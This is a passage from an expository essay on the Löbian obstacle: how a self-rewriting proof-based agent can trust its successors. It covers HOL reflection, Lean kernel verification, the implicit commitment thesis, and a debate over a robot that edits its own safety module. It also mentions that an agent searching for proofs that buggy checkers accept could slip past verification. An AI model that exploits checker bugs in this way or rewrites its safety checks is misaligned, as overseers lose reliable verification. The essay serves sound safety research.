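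4. If □A, then A is true in the model, and therefore A.

About 1,800 lines of code carry out these steps for any sentence A the user supplies, including a false one, and produce the theorem □A → A. A similar procedure gives uniform reflection, which covers every number at once.

By Löb's theorem, HOL can't prove all these implications, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that can't be reached by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. A collection of this size can serve as the universe of sets for the model. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar's earlier result needed a model of set theory to get a model of HOL, while the newer result gets the model of set theory from a simpler axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar note that their assumption is stronger than a model of HOL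 requires, but set theorists have studied it extensively.

The sentence A must not mention the universe of sets, because that universe can't contain a copy of itself. This restriction matters when an agent uses reflection twice. A proof in inner HOL can't use the assumption made in outer HOL to justify trusting inner HOL, so outer HOL always needs one more inaccessible cardinal than inner HOL.

### An operating system that replaces itself

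Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. If every new version must keep the same update mechanism, the programmers need reflection only once. If a new version may change the mechanism, it must be able to justify further updates, and reflection must work repeatedly.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions that it allows to follow it, keep the file safe through t updates. Let LCA(t) mean that there are t inaccessible cardinals, one inside another. The system installs v only after checking a proof in HOL of

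∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)).

The programmers can show that the initial version, v0, meets this requirement too:

1. Suppose v0 installs v. Then HOL proves the requirement for v.
2. Trusting that proof takes one more inaccessible cardinal than the proof assumes. So for every t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).
3. Installing v uses one update. So LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v0), provided v0 itself behaves safely before the update.
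4. The programmers check v0's own behaviour directly, which gives Safe(0, v0). Therefore LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v0) for every t.

The same argument works inside HOL, so a later version can use it to approve its own replacement. Each update adds one inaccessible cardinal to the proof's assumptions but leaves one fewer update to cover, so the requirement stays the same.

Fallenstein and Kumar call this technique model polymorphism because the proof uses a slightly different model for each t. The number t has the same role as κ in Fallenstein's theory Tκ, but with inaccessible cardinals in place of levels of reflection.

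To conclude that the file is safe forever, the designer has to accept LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar justify this by assuming a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal κ so large that there are κ inaccessible cardinals below it. A weaker assumption is enough for this goal if a program can simulate the system. Safe(t, v) is then a Π1 sentence, so the designer only has to assume that HOL is consistent with LCA(t) for each t.

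### The 2016 reviews

The Open Philanthropy Project commissioned three reviews of the paper while considering a grant to MIRI. It published them in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

The outside reviewer called the paper an important milestone and, to their knowledge, the first demonstration of arbitrarily deep reflective reasoning in a general-purpose proof assistant. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not applied their theorem to any self-updating program. They also seemed to have no program verified within HOL that could check a proof attached to an update.

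The missing checker is a serious gap because the argument for v0 starts from the premise that an installed version comes with a valid proof, which is a claim about the checker's code. The paper deals with the logical half of the successor problem and leaves the programming for later work.

Open Philanthropy's two internal reviewers were less convinced that the problem mattered. One called the paper a meaningful step forward but expected practical AI systems to avoid the obstacle by judging their own reliability from evidence, as people do. The other found it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This reviewer suggested easier solutions, such as adding enough reflection axioms for any finite number of successors, or letting an agent improve only certain parts of itself.

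In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted the outside reviewer's account and reported that a follow-up project was progressing slowly because HOL needed work. Soares said MIRI had tried the modular approach and found that it did not help. Soares granted that a finite supply of trust would work in a sense, but said MIRI was using the obstacle to study what current models of reasoning lack and did not intend to build AI systems out of theorem provers. Soares also agreed that principled probabilistic reasoners would probably not face a similar problem. Soares therefore defended the paper as a way to learn about reflection and encourage better verification tools, a more modest claim than that future AI systems will need this theorem.

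### Lean's checker in 2025 and 2026

Lean is a proof assistant with a large mathematics library, Mathlib. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent, assuming ZFC together with n inaccessible cardinals for each n. This assumption resembles the one Fallenstein and Kumar make for an endless series of updates. But the proof covered an earlier version of the logic, not the kernel's code. Lean 4 extended the kernel for speed, and some bugs got in that could make it accept false statements.

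*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean so that Lean can prove theorems about it. The new checker took 59 minutes to check Mathlib and its dependencies, compared with 45 minutes for the original kernel. Its code closely follows the original, so most of the bugs and oddities that Carneiro found in one also appear in the other.

The project also exposed an error in Carneiro's 2019 proof that each expression has essentially only one type. The consistency proof does not depend on that result, but a correctness proof for the checker needs some form of it.

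Carneiro did not try to prove that the checker always finishes. Such a proof would probably imply that Lean is consistent, which a consistent Lean can't prove. Some inputs are also known to make the checking procedure run forever, so Lean4Lean gives up after 1,000 nested calls.

In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2025) left it to Lean's developers to decide whether and when to adopt the verified kernel. Carneiro's 2026 version proves parts of the kernel correct, and the work had already uncovered one soundness bug, since fixed. POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026) announced a talk on verifying large parts of the checker. The largest remaining gap in the theory was inductive types, such as lists, which users define by specifying how to build their members.

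In July 2026 two more bugs came to light in the original kernel. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that a malicious program could exploit if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Six days later, Lean's developers fixed a more serious one in the handling of nested inductive types, the area where Carneiro's theory was still incomplete. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a user had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

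The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but according to the release notes, a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. Using two checkers with different bugs therefore protects better against honest mistakes than against an agent that searches for anything both will accept.

Even a fully verified kernel would not have prevented the false proof of Fermat's last theorem in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The false proof exploited a fault outside the kernel, in the function Lean uses to cut up strings. A parent agent that wants to know its successor acts only on valid proofs must therefore also verify the software around the checker.

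## Whether an agent is entitled to assume its own soundness

Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean starts from an assumption about infinite cardinals that Lean cannot prove. Verifying a checker thus only moves the assumption elsewhere, and a designer who writes it down as an axiom still needs a reason to believe it. Some philosophers think that reason comes from accepting a theory, because anyone who accepts it is already committed to its soundness.

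### The implicit commitment thesis

The implicit commitment thesis, named by the philosopher Walter Dean, holds that whoever accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements in the theory's language that the axioms do not prove. The usual candidates are the reflection principles, such as □A → A. Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories*, trace the idea to Turing and Feferman. In 1939 Turing proposed adding unprovable sentences "seen intuitively to be correct", and in 1962 Feferman wrote that the axioms added by a reflection principle express "a certain trust" in the earlier ones.

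It would be strange to accept the axioms of PA and doubt what follows from them, but it is hard to turn this into an argument. The obvious argument is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so every theorem is true. Brauer (2022, *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*) objects that this requires a theory of truth, which PA does not contain. Someone who accepts PA and a strong enough theory of truth can prove the reflection principles, but then the theory of truth needs justifying.

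Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, asks whether a soundness argument could give anyone a new reason to believe its conclusion, and compares the question to a dispute about perception. Liberals hold that seeing a red wall can justify believing it is red without a prior reason to trust one's eyes. Conservatives require that reason first. A liberal can therefore accept a soundness argument as a source of justification, but for a conservative it gives no new reason, because anyone entitled to use the axioms already needed a reason to trust them.

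Brauer's own argument avoids the notion of truth and relies on certainty, meaning the absence of any mathematical ground for doubt:

1. It is certain that if A is provable from the axioms and the axioms hold, then A.
2. Whatever follows from certainties is also certain.
3. Anyone who is certain of the axioms can therefore be certain of □A → A.

The person must be certain of the axioms under a description they can recognise, such as a list of axioms and schemes. This excludes descriptions like the one used for Turing's theorem, which had an unproved sentence hidden in its definition of the axioms.

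An agent that reasons only in T cannot follow this argument, because it cannot prove line 1. Suppose T has finitely many axioms. T proves each of them, so if it also proved line 1, it would prove □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it would prove A. A person accepts line 1 because they understand what a proof is. A designer can give the agent line 1 as an axiom, but that amounts to giving it local reflection.

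Brauer doubts that the argument works for anything much weaker than certainty. If justification passed from axioms to everything they prove, then anyone justified in believing an inconsistent theory would be justified in believing 0 = 1. Since nobody is ever justified in believing that, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. This is a very demanding notion of justification. The people who used early versions of HOL presumably had good reasons to trust its faulty rule for definitions.

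Other philosophers defend a weaker claim. Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, argues that reflecting on a theory can give us a kind of warrant called an entitlement, which warrants our belief that the theory is consistent without justifying it. Reasoning in a theory is pointless if the theory proves everything, so someone reasoning in it may presuppose that it is consistent, provided they have no reason to doubt this and no more secure assumption from which to argue for it. Brauer accepts this but considers it a weaker result. If the aim is only to keep reasoning useful, even consistency is more than we need, since an inconsistent theory would work as well if its shortest proof of a contradiction were too long for anyone to reach.

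### Two principles that yield uniform reflection

Łełyk and Nicolai think that a better argument is available. They derive uniform reflection from two principles about what a person who accepts T is committed to:

- **Invariance.** If a simple program can turn every proof in another theory into a proof in T, and a weak theory of arithmetic can verify this, then the person has all the commitments of the other theory.
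- **Axiomatic reflection.** If the weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then the person is committed to "every number has φ".

Neither principle adds anything to a theory such as PA by itself. Together they close the gap between each proof and all proofs that stopped the valve machine at the beginning. For any particular number p, T proves "if p codes a proof of A, then A". The derivation continues as follows:

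1. Form a new theory T′ by adding all these conditionals to T as axioms, one for each p.
2. T already proves them, by a method that a simple program can carry out, so invariance makes the commitments of T′ commitments of T.
3. The conditionals are now axioms, so axiomatic reflection applies to T′ and gives "for every p, if p codes a proof of A, then A".
4. This is □A → A, and by step 2 it is a commitment of anyone who accepts T.

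Using φ(x) in place of A gives uniform reflection in the same way.

Axiomatic reflection requires the weak theory to prove the general statement that φ(n) is an axiom for every n, not just each separate instance. Suppose the separate instances were enough. We could then describe PA with some redundant axioms by including, for each n, the sentence "no number below n codes a contradiction in ZFC" if it is true. PA proves every such sentence by calculation. If ZFC is consistent, all of them are axioms, and anyone who accepted PA would be committed to the consistency of ZFC, although their reasons for accepting PA have nothing to do with infinite sets. The actual principle avoids this because the weak theory cannot prove that all the sentences are axioms.

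Łełyk and Nicolai argue that axiomatic reflection is safer than uniform reflection because a program can check whether a sentence is an axiom. This is true of axiomatic reflection alone, but invariance lets us turn any suitable list of theorems into axioms. Anyone who doubts uniform reflection therefore has equal reason to doubt axiomatic reflection combined with invariance. That doubt is warranted for some theories. For example, PA + "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence" is Σ1-sound, but adding uniform reflection makes it inconsistent. An agent that used this theory only for halting claims would be using it reliably, but axiomatic reflection and invariance would commit it to a contradiction.

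The commitments continue past T+1. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* applies the same reasoning to the enlarged theory and repeats it through the transfinite levels of the ladder. A finished agent has to reason at some particular level, so a designer who accepts the thesis is always committed to more than the agent's axioms state.

### Accepting a theory and nothing beyond it

Dean objects to the thesis because some people accept a theory on the grounds that they think it marks the limit of what their reasons support. Dean calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept statements the theory cannot prove.

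One example is a finitist, who recognises only finite objects and explicit constructions on them. In William Tait's account, the finitist can accept each theorem of primitive recursive arithmetic, a system weaker than PA, but cannot see that the system as a whole is valid because the finitist has no general concept of a function. Brauer answers that the thesis does not apply here, since the finitist never accepts the theory under a description that covers all of it.

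The other example comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA proves exactly the truths we can perceive from our grasp of the natural numbers. On this view, we need ideas about infinity to see that Goodstein's theorem is true, and we need the concept of a formal proof to see that PA is consistent. As Colclough (2024) explains in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, a person with this view may well believe that PA is consistent, but not on the basis of accepting PA.

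Brauer concedes that a very intelligent animal might grasp the axioms of PA and reason with them without having the concept of a proof, and that such an animal would have no commitment to reflection. Brauer therefore limits the thesis to creatures that have the concept. Łełyk and Nicolai make no such concession. They argue that no theory is epistemically stable, because anyone who accepts PA can recognise its axioms, and their two principles require nothing more. They suggest that Dean's defenders could speak of *working in* a theory instead of accepting it.

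That description fits the valve machine better than either side's account of acceptance. The machine derives theorems of T and acts on them, and its design includes no further attitude towards T as a whole. The thesis therefore applies most naturally to the designer, who chose T under a description and believes in it. A designer who picks a weak theory to assume as little as possible still assumes that it is sound.

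Colclough tries to reconcile the two sides by letting the commitments lie outside the language of arithmetic. Accepting PA might commit a person to axioms about truth that prove no new arithmetical sentences, which would leave PA stable as far as arithmetic is concerned. But these commitments are useless to an agent whose licences are arithmetical sentences, because they don't let it prove any new licences.

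### What evidence could support each assumption

An agent or its designer might instead look for evidence that T is reliable.

| Assumption about T | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| Consistency | A proof of a contradiction in T |
| Σ1-soundness | A trustworthy argument that a program runs forever although T proves that it halts |
| ω-consistency | A proof in T that some number lacks P, and a trustworthy argument that T proves P of each number |
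| Soundness | A trustworthy argument that some theorem of T is false |

A machine can mechanically check the evidence in the first row. If people search T for years and find no contradiction, that supports its consistency, at least for proofs of manageable length.

The evidence in the second row has to come from outside T, because a consistent T that proves a program halts cannot also prove that it runs forever. We reject PA + ¬Con(PA) because we have reasons to believe that PA is consistent. Running programs would not show us the theory's error. PA correctly proves that a program that computes the Goodstein sequence from 4 until it reaches 0 will halt, and PA + ¬Con(PA) wrongly proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will halt, but both programs would still be running after the age of the universe.

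Deadlines do not solve this problem, although they solved several earlier ones. If a finite calculation can show that one of a theory's theorems is false, the theory is inconsistent. Running programs can therefore reveal an inconsistency, but not that a consistent theory is Σ1-unsound.

An agent would have serious difficulty learning from its record whether its theory T is Σ1-sound. Suppose the valve machine logs every theorem of the form "this program halts" and marks it correct when the program halts. If T is consistent, every entry the machine settles will be correct, whether or not T is Σ1-sound, because the false theorems remain unsettled forever. Even a machine that reasoned in PA + ¬Con(PA) would find no errors among its settled entries. The growing list of unsettled entries would be a warning only if the machine had some independent idea of how long the programs should take, and the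 Goodstein sequence shows how long a program can run before it halts.

Readings from the plant can be more informative. If T includes a model of the pipes and predicts a pressure below 80 at noon, a gauge reading can show that the prediction is false. But this tests the designer's assumptions about the pipes, and T's arithmetic can be unsound even if its model of the pipes is accurate.

### Agents that can read their own code

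An agent could also try to learn about its theory by examining the program that implements it, but Brauer's argument limits this. It implies that nobody can be certain that a particular program lists exactly the mathematical statements they are certain of. If they were, they could also be certain that the listed statements are consistent, but the listed statements do not prove this.

Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, gives the corresponding result for machines. Take a theory whose language is arithmetic plus a symbol K, where KA means that this very theory proves A. It can have two kinds of axioms about itself:

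- **Truth axioms**, KA → A for each A.
- **Code axioms**, KA ↔ "program e lists A" for each A, with a particular program e.

Under mild further conditions, a theory with both kinds is untrue. A short version of the argument uses the diagonal lemma to find a sentence G equivalent to "program e does not list G":

1. By the truth axiom, KG implies G.
2. By the code axiom, KG implies that program e lists G, which is ¬G.
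3. So ¬KG. By the code axiom again, program e does not list G, which is G.
4. The theory has now proved G, so KG is true.
5. If program e lists G, then G is a false theorem. If it does not, the code axiom for G is false.

William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that a true theory can have all the truth axioms and also state that some program lists its theorems, without identifying the program. Alexander showed that a true theory can state exactly which program lists its theorems if it leaves out the truth axioms. In both results, the theory makes its claims about itself one formula at a time, not as a single general statement.

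Suppose a designer gives the valve machine the truth axioms and tells it that it is a program, but not which one. On day 400 it reads its source code and learns that it is program e. If it then adds code axioms for e, with K covering everything it will prove from then on, at least one of its axioms or theorems will be false. It can safely add the weaker axiom that program e lists what it could prove *before* it read the code. The machine then trusts its earlier self, and its new theory is stronger than the earlier one, as T+1 is stronger than T.

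Hiding the code is impractical for a machine that is supposed to rewrite itself, but dropping the truth axioms is practical. An ordinary proof-based agent does without these axioms. It can work out which program it is, but it cannot prove that the program's theorems are true.

Alexander extends the results to families of theories that refer to one another. If the family's order has no infinite descending chain, each theory can include the exact code of every lower theory, state that those theories and itself are true, and state that some program lists each theory in the family. A parent of this kind can trust a successor whose code it has read, but it cannot also recognise that successor as an exact copy of itself, because it would then know its own code.

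Some orders with infinite descending chains also allow such families, though Alexander's proof does not construct one. By Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem about Σ2-soundness, no program could list an infinite sequence of successors from such a family. If the theories can also state basic facts about computable ordinals, no order with an infinite descending chain allows such a family.

### The belief that every reasoner already has

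The LessWrong post on escaping the Löbian obstacle, discussed earlier, proposes to avoid these difficulties by claiming that every agent that uses a logic L already believes, without proving it, that L is sound. A commenter replied that such an agent is in effect using a stronger system, which it still cannot trust.

The post's author and the commenter then argued at length about what the unstated belief does. The author maintained that it describes how L's symbols relate to the world, that no logic can contain this information about itself, and that the agent's reasoning stays the same. The author's example was a chess program, which contains no statement that its rules are the correct ones. The commenter agreed about the program but concluded that it follows the rules without endorsing them. An agent that never uses the belief as a premise will plan exactly like an agent without it, and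 the original problem was about planning.

The commenter's argument is stronger. An agent that acts on every proof in L behaves as if L were sound, and an observer can describe that behaviour as a belief. But to approve a successor, the parent needs the soundness of L as a premise, just as it needed the axiom □A → A and not only the rule that infers A from □A.

When an agent adopts the belief that its theory is sound as a premise, it gets only a stronger theory, whose own soundness it has not yet assumed. The implicit commitment thesis can justify each such addition in turn, but never a single theory that includes all of its own commitments.

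The post's author also hoped that agents would test their logic against the world and revise it when it failed. The commenter doubted that an agent could check a claim about all numbers, or about distant parts of the world, this way. The doubt is well founded for arithmetic, because such tests can expose only inconsistencies.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

In another online discussion, a graduate student who worked on machine learning and program verification argued that MIRI's researchers were studying the wrong problem. People predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and programmers routinely prove facts about software even though no algorithm can decide such facts for every program. An AI could likewise confine itself to changes that are easy to verify. It might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, overestimate the possible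 transitions between them, and check the resulting finite diagram. Or it could require every proposed change to come with a proof of its safety.

One of the MIRI workshop participants replied that the problem starts with the last suggestion, and that nobody had claimed useful proofs about programs are impossible. The critic was confident in the design because they inferred that a change is safe from a proof that it is safe. The AI needs the same inference when it considers a successor that will follow the same rule, but it cannot make that inference within its own theory. Detailed verification cannot replace the inference over a long series of rewrites. The programmers of version 1 cannot examine version 1,000,000, which version 999,999 will design using principles that nobody yet understands. Both the programmers and version 1 have to argue from the way each version chooses the next.

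The participant also argued that informal reasoning would not be reliable enough for a self-improving system, which might make billions of mostly small changes. As noted earlier, small risks add up over many rewrites, and proofs from true axioms avoid this. However, all the proofs rely on the same axioms, so a false assumption about T could affect every change at once. The overall risk is at least as great as the designer's doubt about T's soundness for the relevant sentences, and a long record of successful proofs does little to reduce that doubt for anything beyond consistency.

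The critic mainly complained that nobody had produced a concrete system that ran into the obstacle. The participant admitted this and explained that nobody could yet write down any self-rewriting AI of the relevant kind. Another commenter proposed as a test case a cake-baking robot whose safety module vetoes any plan likely to press a button that would kill a puppy. The robot may edit its own code, including the module, if the module approves. The commenter asked whether the module would really refuse to let the robot replace a slow sorting algorithm with a faster one.

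The module need not refuse the change. It can prove that both algorithms give the same output for every input, and if timing does not matter, the robot will behave as it would have without the change. This proof requires no trust in future proofs. Milawa's users replace its proof checker on similar grounds. Ordinary verification can handle a great many changes of this type, which supports the critic.

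But such a proof shows only that the new robot is as safe as the old one, and the old robot may still rewrite its safety module later. The obstacle returns if the module has to prove that the robot will be safe from now on, because it must then reason about changes it has not yet seen and will approve only because they come with proofs.
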